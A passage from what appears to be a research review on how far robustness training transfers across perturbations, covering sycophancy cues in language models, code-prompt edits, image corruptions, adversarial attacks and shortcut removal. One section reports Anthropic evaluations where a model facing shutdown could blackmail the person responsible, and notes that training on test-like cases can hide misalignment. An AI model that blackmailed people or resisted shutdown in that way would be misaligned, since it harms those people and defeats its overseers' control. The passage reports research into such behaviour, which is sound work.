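Here pₖ is the share of variants that received answer k. Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero, and a split of seven, two and one gives 1.16 bits. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after either BCT or the control training, so learning to ignore suggestions did not make the model answer more consistently when questions were reworded. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

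The position test is weaker evidence because it changed the task as well as the perturbation. The model was trained on answering factual questions but tested on judging which of two replies was better. Reordering the options in the factual questions would have separated the effects of the two changes. Imran and colleagues did not test positional bias because it needs a different scoring procedure, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin did not include it among their five held-out cues.

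GPT-3.5 also did not learn to ignore all inserted text. BCT reduced the effect of an inserted argument for a wrong option by only 11%. Chua and colleagues propose that arguments work differently, by supplying flawed reasoning that the model copies. But BCT reduced the effect of "Are you sure?" by two-thirds, even though that question names no option.

Moving the cue is a sharper test of whether a model has learned to disregard suggestions in general, because such a model should disregard the same sentence wherever it appears. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained with every cue before the question, then tested with cues before or after the answer options. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama follow cues more than it had originally. Cues near the end might be stronger, so the researchers also compared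 combinations of wording and position that had swayed the original model about equally. On Llama, ACT still removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options but only 17% when it came after them. RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on the cue's position.

A model can learn something as specific as ignoring suggestions near the start of a prompt. GPT-3.5 probably learned something broader because Chua and colleagues varied the suggestions' position as well as their wording. In the newer experiments too, varying the position changed where the training worked.

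Cues may transfer to one another because they act through shared parts of the model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. On questions where a cue had changed the answer, they reset selected heads to their values without the cue. In three of five models, resetting eight selected heads restored 69–92% of the original answers across four types of cue, while resetting eight random heads restored at most 8%. In the two models where they left out one type of cue when choosing heads, resetting the chosen heads still restored 60–98% of the answers that type had changed.

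Training that weakened these heads could reduce the effect of all four cues, but it would have no obvious effect on a model that misreads a paraphrase. The later experiments suggest that consistency training often acts elsewhere. For ACT and the attention method, Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that most of the change was in layers before the shared heads. After training, resetting the heads still corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues caused. If the training mainly stops the trained cue from reaching the shared heads, other cues can still act through them, which would explain why transfer is only partial.

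### When the user's words should matter

Ignoring what a user adds is sometimes a mistake. Chua and colleagues tested for this with tasks such as copying a passage exactly, including its small errors. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5% in the control and to 45.0% after BCT. The user's words determine the correct answer in these tasks, so the larger drop after BCT is a sign of over-invariance. They suggest that the model had begun to ignore instructions that looked misleading.

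Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested whether trained models still follow correct cues. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then added a cue naming either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two drops differed by at most seven percentage points.

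This is a loss of useful help but weak evidence of lost understanding. The cues contained no evidence, and the model couldn't answer these questions unaided, so it had little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. The original models didn't do so reliably either. But a real user may know something the model doesn't, and training in which four out of five suggestions are wrong teaches the model to discount the user's suggestion. Changing BCT's target responses according to whether the cue was right mostly weakened the training instead of making it selective.

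### Typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences in programming tasks

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of programming instructions rather than adding cues to them. They made character edits (such as typos), word edits (such as synonyms) and sentence edits (such as changes of tense). They fine-tuned six versions of small code-writing models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on about 30,000 examples. For each one, they compared the original model, a model fine-tuned on unaltered examples and models fine-tuned on altered ones.

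They measured robustness as relative degradation:

D = (accuracy on original prompts − accuracy on altered prompts) / accuracy on original prompts

| Average of six models | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on unaltered examples | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered examples | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

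Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 65 of the 70 points by which degradation fell. Without the middle row, the whole improvement would appear to come from training on perturbations. Part of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning may also have little to do with wording. Sentence edits alone cut the accuracy of the original StarCoderBase-1B from 15.3% to 3.4%, a surprisingly large loss for changes of tense and round-trip translations. The original models may have performed poorly because of some other feature of the altered prompts, a problem that fine-tuning on any set of instructions would fix.

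The further gain from altered examples is smaller than it appears from the degradation figures. Accuracy rose by only half a point on altered prompts and fell by a full point on original prompts. Both changes reduce D, and the fall on original prompts contributes more. Results also varied by model, with CodeLlama-7B gaining 3.9 points on altered prompts and DeepSeek-Coder losing 2.8.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues also report results for StarCoderBase-1B when training and testing used different kinds of edit. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with one model per row.

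| Fine-tuning examples | Original prompts | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character edits | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence edits | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Models trained on one kind of edit and tested on another can be compared with the model fine-tuned on unaltered examples in six cases. The models trained on edits degraded less in four cases but were more accurate in only two, so lower degradation doesn't by itself show general repair. The clearest case is the model trained on word edits, whose accuracy fell only from 17.1% to 16.5% when the words changed. The ordinary fine-tuned model still solved more problems, both with and without word edits. The word-edit model's accuracy fell less mainly because it had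 become worse at the original prompts.

Training on all three kinds of edit gave the best scores on character and word edits and the second-best on sentence edits. The test included only kinds of edit used in training, so this result supports training on a wide range of edits but doesn't show that robustness transfers to new kinds. The benchmark has only 161 problems, and most of the differences in scores are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the results give little reason to think that training on typos makes a model robust to synonyms.

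### Training on cases that resemble a behavioural test

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, is about the conduct of the company's Claude models instead of the presentation of test questions. Its tests place a model in invented situations where misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. In one, the model faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible. A developer can train a model on similar situations until it behaves well, but as with reordered options, the improvement may not extend to situations unlike the test.

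Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 test-like situations, with responses in which the model did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it.

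Training on conversations about other people's dilemmas generalised further than training on test-like cases. In these conversations, a user asks for advice about a situation in which breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model answers carefully, in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. This set had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the larger set of test-like cases, but it matched that set's result on the three tests and produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the audit.

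The title suggests that the reasons made the difference, and one experiment supports this. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to follow the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, close to the starting rate, so moving the dilemma from the model to the user was not enough. The larger set of test-like cases also contained ethical reasoning but did not improve the audit results. Good transfer therefore seems to have required both explanations and situations unlike the test.

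Other material that did not resemble the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused software tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety conversations, and the model improved faster on the tests. The users' requests stayed the same and none needed the tools, so the variety helped without adding examples of the tested behaviour.

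## Older experiments on image and text classifiers

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tested transfer between perturbations on image and text classifiers, often with more kinds of perturbation than the language-model experiments above. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dog" or "clock". Blur, fog and speckled pixels are answer-preserving edits as long as the object stays recognisable, and a computer can apply them to any number of pictures. Most image experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, or CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 categories.

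### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained classifiers from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 everyday categories. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When tested on the distortion they had trained on, the networks outperformed people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But a network trained on either kind of noise scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other, although the two look much alike to people.

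Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, including one kind of noise but not the other. Each network did well on all eight, but reached only 11–14% on the noise it had not seen, where a specialised network scored above 70%. This is a clear case of narrow repair. The test was severe, though, because the uniform-noise pictures were also grey and had their contrast cut to 30%, so a network that had never seen uniform noise faced several changes at once.

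Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues got a better result from the same basic idea in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) to half the pictures. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions spanning noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

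The published averages imply that accuracy rose by about 32 points on the three noise corruptions, from 27% to 59%, but by only five points on the other corruptions, so the general repair was modest. Rusak and colleagues also chose the strength of the noise by its results on this same benchmark. One fixed strength gave the 47.1%, while a mixture of five weaker ones gave 45.2%. Their main comparison doesn't include a network trained for equally long on clean pictures, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

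They point out that the earlier experiment used much heavier noise. It also trained from scratch and tested transfer on a second kind of noise, while they tested it on blur, weather and digital effects. Any of these differences could explain why one group found almost no transfer and the other found some.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog

An average can also hide that a model's weakness has moved from one kind of corruption to another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent. AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of image transformations. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from that mixture because the test contained them. Each figure in the last column comes from a separate network trained on every corruption in the benchmark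 except the one it was tested on.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
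| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 | 90.6 |

Training on noise helped with other kinds of noise, with glass blur and with pixelation, but it cost 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Over all 15 corruptions, average accuracy still rose from 77% to 83%. A second summary, the mean corruption error, gives a less cheerful picture:

mCE = (1/K) Σ Eₖ(f) / Eₖ(f₀)

Here K is the number of corruptions, Eₖ(f) is the trained network's error on corruption k, and Eₖ(f₀) is the ordinary network's error on it. Noise training multiplied the error by 0.24 on shot noise, but by 2.8 on fog and 2.4 on contrast. The mean ratio was 0.98, which is almost no improvement. Whether the training looks like a success therefore depends on which of two reasonable averages is used.

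Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes of brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Networks can use both, and correctly classified over 30% of ImageNet pictures reduced to globs of colour and about 50% of pictures reduced to detail too faint for people to see. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a network trained on noise learns to rely on the broad pattern, which fog and low contrast disturb.

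The frequency explanation has limits. The same researchers trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. If frequency were the full explanation, this should have improved the network's accuracy on fog, but its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

In the same study, noise training on ImageNet also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. Average accuracy on the nine corruptions other than noise hardly changed, going from roughly 53.5% to 53.7%, whereas Rusak and colleagues gained nearly five points on a slightly different set. Yin and colleagues added noise to every picture, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by two points. Rusak and colleagues left half the pictures clean, which may have kept their network from discarding fine detail altogether, but neither group tested that.

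The results in the last column of the table are more encouraging than those of the all-but-one experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the training corruptions resembled the held-out one. The network that had never seen shot noise had trained on speckle noise and impulse noise, which are very similar to it. Fewer of the training corruptions resembled fog, and the gain on fog was only 0.6 points.

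### Attacks chosen to do the most damage

Random noise is a mild test, because most random changes do little harm. Another line of work lets an attacker search for the change that does the most damage, within a limit on its size. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the limit is

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the budget and p says how to measure size. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. With p = 1, it is the sum of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance. Changing four pixels by 0.1 each has a size of 0.1 under the first measure, 0.4 under the second and 0.2 under the third. Changing one pixel by 0.4 has a size of 0.4 under all three. Adversarial training runs the attack during training and teaches the network the right label for each attacked picture. It is targeted augmentation with the worst examples the attacker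 can find.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against five types of attack: the three above, one that alters a picture's JPEG encoding, and elastic deformation, which bends the picture. They then tested every network against 32 attacks of different types and strengths. How well robustness carried over to other attacks depended heavily on the attack used in training. Training against strong elastic deformation generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks and lowered it against all the other types. Networks trained with the straight-line measure were slightly less accurate against largest-change attacks than networks trained on those attacks, but more accurate against everything else.

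Kang and colleagues also show that the range of attack strengths tested can make results misleading. If a tester uses strong attacks of one type and weak attacks of another, the first type will look harder to resist. Tests of language models have the same problem, since there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a typo with that of a paraphrase.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that some trade-offs are unavoidable, at least in an invented task. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. Each of d weak features is a random number with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d is tiny.

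If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η is 0.03. When y is +1, the weak features add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the average sum from 300 to −300 but can barely change x₀. An attacker who may make changes totalling 2 can turn x₀ from +1 to −1 but can only move the average sum from 300 to 298. Relying on x₀ therefore protects a classifier only from the first attacker, and relying on the sum protects it only from the second. The theorem shows that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

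Tramèr and Boneh stress that real data are far less simple. A photograph may have features that survive both attacks, in which case relocation is avoidable. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on largest-change attacks withstood 71.0% of them, but only 16.4% of pictures were safe when the attacker could also choose a total-change attack. Training on both raised that share to 61.1%. Without a trade-off, it could have been 66.2%, so the trade-off was real but small compared with the benefit of covering both attacks.

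Networks trained on two kinds of perturbation were less accurate when an attacker could combine them than when it could use only one at a time. A second CIFAR-10 network, trained on largest-change attacks and on small rotations and shifts, classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could use either kind and 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Similarly, a model trained separately on typos and on reordered options may still fail on a misspelled question with reordered options.

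Training clearly hid a weakness in one of the MNIST networks. The usual attacks find damaging changes to a picture by following the slope of the network's error. This network learned internal thresholds that left the error flat around each picture, so the attacks had no slope to follow and the network appeared to resist them. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Attacks that do not use slopes cut the network's accuracy to 52%.

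Later work proposed better ways to train against several attacks at once. One such paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), cautions that stronger attacks, restarted from several random points, might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures. The drop may be small, because Tramèr and Boneh list 20 restarts for their gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training was a poor way to make networks resist ordinary image corruptions. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. Some of that gap came from a general loss of accuracy, because the adversarially trained network also scored about 15 points lower on clean images. Training on noise did help against adversarial attacks. The noise-trained network withstood 28% of weak attacks that limited the largest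 change to any pixel, compared with 18% for the ordinary network.

### Does similarity explain the gains?

By 2020, several augmentation methods had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C, and their developers had deliberately left the benchmark's own corruptions out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that this precaution was too weak. In one experiment, they trained networks on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. None of the training pictures had motion blur, but the networks did much better on motion blur, because overlaid copies look blurred. Augmentations that changed only colour gave no such gain.

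To measure resemblance, they describe each transformation t by how much it moves a picture in an ordinary network's last hidden layer, averaged over many pictures. Call this f(t). The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where a ranges over sampled training transformations and f̄(c) is the corruption's average. The formula uses the nearest training example and ignores how common it is. That choice came from another experiment, in which impulse noise and motion blur shared the training set. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training pictures had fallen almost to zero.

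Mintun and colleagues built 512 training schemes from nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error on that corruption was above 0.6, so closer schemes usually did better. The team then made a new benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, with severities set so that an ordinary network had about the same error on both. The table, calculated from their results, shows by how many points each method reduced the error.

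| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on unlike corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Style transfer (pictures repainted in artistic styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Adversarial noise (from Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix (two varied sets of distortions) | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| AugMix alone | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
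| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

Every method lost part of its gain, and the narrowest method lost the most. Networks that owed their robustness to other things, such as architecture or more data, showed no consistent drop, so the losses were not simply due to a harder benchmark. The remaining gains were uneven. AugMix cut the error on bright streaks called inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 76.4%, but it cut the error on one new kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2%. Without that noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no advantage over ordinary training.

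Much of the apparent general improvement therefore came from similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions, although the best methods kept over half of their improvement on corruptions chosen to be unlike the old ones. Mintun and colleagues recommend varied augmentations because adding dissimilar ones has little downside, and each raises the chance of being close to some future corruption. They also suggest splitting the corruptions into training, validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. Developers could do the same with the perturbations they use on language models.

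Augmentation has remained the standard remedy. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruptions, calls it a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. The paper cites Yin and colleagues in support, but their networks trained with noise got worse at handling fog and contrast changes, so the improvement can be consistent only on average.

### From artificial changes to real ones

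All these corruptions come from a program. Real pictures also differ in lighting, angle, setting and much else that nobody has specified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on artificial changes and on new, unaltered photographs. They corrected for the fact that better classifiers do better everywhere. Their measure is effective robustness:

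ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ the accuracy on the new pictures, and β the accuracy on new pictures that ordinary classifiers with the same acc₁ usually reach. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new one. A classifier with 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of three points. A classifier with a higher score on both may have none. Audits of language models could use the same correction, since accuracy predicted most of the differences in stability that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured.

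Resistance to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to the new photographs. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with resistance to corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. Training on much larger and more varied sets of pictures was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work. One network trained on 300 million pictures had slightly negative effective robustness.

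One video test shows why a second measure is needed. Adversarially trained networks were steadier than expected across neighbouring frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their accuracy on the worst frames was, on average, 8.5 points lower than that of the networks they were based on. They had become steadier but less useful, as had the code-writing model whose accuracy fell less under word edits because it had got worse at the unedited versions.

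Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion using other real pictures. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on these from 63.9% to 53.2% and barely changed the error on ordinary photographs. Every method that had helped with artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 blurry photographs from the web. These results are the strongest evidence in this literature that such training can make a model more robust in general, because no program produced the test pictures.

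The same training failed on other kinds of images. When classifiers trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, the error roughly doubled to 56.7%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographed from new angles or partly hidden, no method helped much more than better ordinary accuracy would predict. Hendrycks and colleagues think augmentation mainly stops networks from relying on texture, which helps with paintings and blur but not with French architecture. A larger network with no special training achieved about half of the improvement on renditions.

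The two groups disagreed less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues later tested DeepAugment with AugMix on the renditions and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Mintun and colleagues propose that training on artificial changes helps models handle real ones when the two look alike. That fits the results for the blurry photographs and the shopfronts, but they did not measure this similarity for real pictures, so it remains a reasonable guess.

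### Distracting sentences, typos and rewritten examples

Text classifiers had similar problems. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) mentions sentiment classifiers that relied on the distribution of very common words instead of meaning. Researchers built challenge sets, which are collections of questions designed to defeat such shortcuts, and then asked how training on these sets would affect the classifiers.

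Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer a question by picking out words from a paragraph. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in a certain Super Bowl, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of quarterback Jeff Dean in a "Champ Bowl". Programs often answered "Jeff Dean". The researchers then retrained one program on paragraphs that included such sentences. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the program's answer and the right one.

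| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distracting sentence at the end, as in training | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distracting sentence at the start, with new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained program gained 36 points on the version it was trained on and five on the altered one. It had apparently learned to discount the last sentence, or the particular false answers, but little about whether a sentence answers a question. Without the third row, retraining would have seemed to fix the problem nearly completely. Nine years later, the language models that Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained failed in much the same way when a suggestion moved to the end of the prompt.

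Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation programs that read text letter by letter. They scrambled letters, swapped neighbouring ones, imitated typing errors and inserted real human spelling mistakes. Training on one kind of error mainly helped with that kind. Training on several kinds helped with each of them, but programs trained only on artificial errors still did badly on human ones. Scrambling ignores sound, whereas a person who writes "definately" is guessing from pronunciation. Taori and colleagues cite this result as a parallel to their finding of limited transfer between artificial and natural changes.

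When retraining does close a gap, the reason may lie in the model or in its earlier training data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest fine-tuning a model on a small number of challenge examples and tracking its scores on both the challenge set and the original test set.

| After a little training on challenge examples | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Challenge score recovers, original score holds | The original training data lacked such examples |
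| Challenge score stays low | The model cannot easily learn what the challenge requires |
| Challenge score improves, original score falls | The two sets differ in labels or in useful shortcuts |

Some challenge sets stopped being hard after models trained on a few examples from them, while others stayed hard. The sets that stopped being hard included ones that added an empty phrase, such as "and true is true", to a sentence. A model that recovers quickly could already do the task and only needed to learn that the phrase was irrelevant, but it may not ignore a different irrelevant phrase. Jia and Liang's program would pass if judged only on the first two rows of their table, so the method also needs an altered challenge set.

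Counterfactual augmentation tries to avoid teaching a model narrow lessons. A person makes the smallest edit that reverses an example's correct label, and the model trains on both versions. If "a gripping film" becomes "a dull film", only the changed word can explain the new label. In principle, this teaches the model which features matter as well as which do not.

Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the method's effectiveness depends on which features people edit. If the editors mostly swap adjectives, adjectives become such a good guide to the label that the model may neglect negation, which matters just as much in "I can't call this gripping". The edited features were useful, but training on them could lead to over-invariance by keeping the model from learning useful features that nobody had edited. It could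 also strengthen some existing shortcuts. Joshi and He trace the problem to a lack of variety in the edits, much as Mintun and colleagues did for images.

### What carries over to large pretrained models

The testing methods from these older experiments carry over best to language models. Besides the controls the language-model experiments already needed, the image studies suggest reporting results for each perturbation separately, because noise training improved average performance but worsened performance on fog.

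Training transferred in a partly similar way in the older image experiments and the recent cue experiments by Chua and colleagues and by Gupta, Zhang and Jin. In both, the gains were largest on the trained perturbation and smaller and uneven on unforeseen ones. More varied training helped in both fields, but it did not remove the weakness to changes unlike any in training, such as inverse sparkles for the image classifiers and swapped replies for GPT-3.5.

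The sizes of these effects don't carry over to large language models. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a single task, so the networks' only exposure to noise came from the experiment. A large language model is trained on a great deal of misspelled, reworded and badly formatted text before it is fine-tuned. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained language models handled many natural changes moderately well, and ordinary typos do little harm to the performance of a recent model like Claude Opus 4.5. Targeted training therefore has less room to improve such a model, and may also do it less harm.

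Mintun and colleagues' measure of distance between image changes has no good equivalent for multiple-choice questions. Overlaid copies of an image look like blur, and the resemblance can be measured in a network's hidden layer. It is harder to say whether reordering the answer options is closer to paraphrasing the question or to changing the option labels, so a tester can't easily tell whether a held-out perturbation is a demanding test or nearly the same as one used in training.

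Pretraining can expose a model to the kinds of perturbation later used to test it, a problem that the older experiments mostly avoided. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Its error on artistic renditions was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same design without those pictures. But Instagram is full of drawings and toys, so the network may already have been trained on similar renditions. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet ten times larger hardly helped. A language model trained on much of the web has usually been trained on the perturbations held out of fine-tuning, so good performance on them may owe more to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

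## Theory of partial coverage: when removing one shortcut exposes another

Training image classifiers on noise made them worse at handling fog, which is a case of relocation. Other researchers have asked when to expect relocation. They study what happens when a classifier relies on several shortcuts and training neutralises only some of them.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts: the background and a second object beside the car. The classifier must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as country roads, and country objects, such as cows. The two shortcuts are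 independent, so both fail to match the car in only one training picture in 400.

Several methods for removing shortcuts need each training picture to be labeled with the kind of background or object it contains. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of one such method, domain-independent training, when it had labels for one shortcut or for both. The accuracies are calculated from the published gaps, and the first column uses the same mix of pictures as training.

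| Labels used | Training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Object | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |
| Both | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |

Correcting for the background lowered accuracy by 19 points on pictures with a misleading object, and correcting for the object lowered it by 24 points on pictures with a misleading background. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game where hitting one mole makes another pop up. When given labels for only one shortcut, all four label-based methods they tested widened the accuracy gap for the other by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

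The same results show some progress, though the name suggests that the player never makes any. In all eight combinations of method and single label, accuracy rose on the pictures where both shortcuts mislead, most of which the ordinary classifier had got wrong.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers treat a watermark as a sign of a carton, because many of the carton pictures in the training set have one. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures repainted in other styles, which discourages reliance on texture, seemed to strengthen this shortcut, since the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures. Most of the other increases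 on ImageNet were also small.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes a remedy that trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut, plus a component that estimates which layer suits a given picture. On UrbanCars, this method kept every accuracy gap below six points, but it needs a list of the shortcuts in advance. The paper leaves a theoretical explanation of why removing one shortcut exposes another to future work.

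### Shortcuts as votes

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers such an explanation, using a linear model with two possible answers. One feature, the core, determines the correct answer, and the others are shortcuts. Each feature votes for an answer with a fixed weight, and the classifier picks the answer with the larger total. If a feature points to the correct answer in a share u of the training examples, logistic regression, a standard way of fitting such weights, gives it the weight

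λ(u) = log(u / (1 − u))

A feature that is right 88% of the time has a weight of about 2. The weight is about 3 at 95%, about 1.5 at 82%, and zero at 50%. In this model, targeted augmentation works by lowering a shortcut's reliability to 50%.

Suppose the appendicitis question has two options. The core is the model's reading of the scan, with a weight of 2. The first shortcut is the options' position, with a weight of 3, and the second is their length, with a weight of 1.5, because correct options in the practice questions tended to be longer. The margin is the weight behind the correct answer minus the weight against it:

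M = s_c + (sum of s_j for shortcuts that agree) − (sum of s_j for shortcuts that mislead)

Here s_c is the core's weight, s_j is the weight of shortcut j, and the sums exclude every shortcut that training has neutralised. The classifier is right when M is positive.

| Shortcut neutralised | Neither misleads | Position misleads | Length misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
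| Length | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Position | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When only position misleads, the original model is right by a margin of 0.5 because length supports the correct answer. Neutralising length removes that support, so the margin falls to −1 and the model gets the question wrong, even though its worst-case margin improves from −2.5 to −1. If the developer neutralises position instead, the model is right in every case, although it still uses length.

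### What partial coverage guarantees

Alavi proves that these patterns hold for any number of shortcuts. Let U be the set that training has not neutralised. The worst case is the one in which all of them mislead, and its margin is

M_worst = s_c − Σ s_j, summed over j in U

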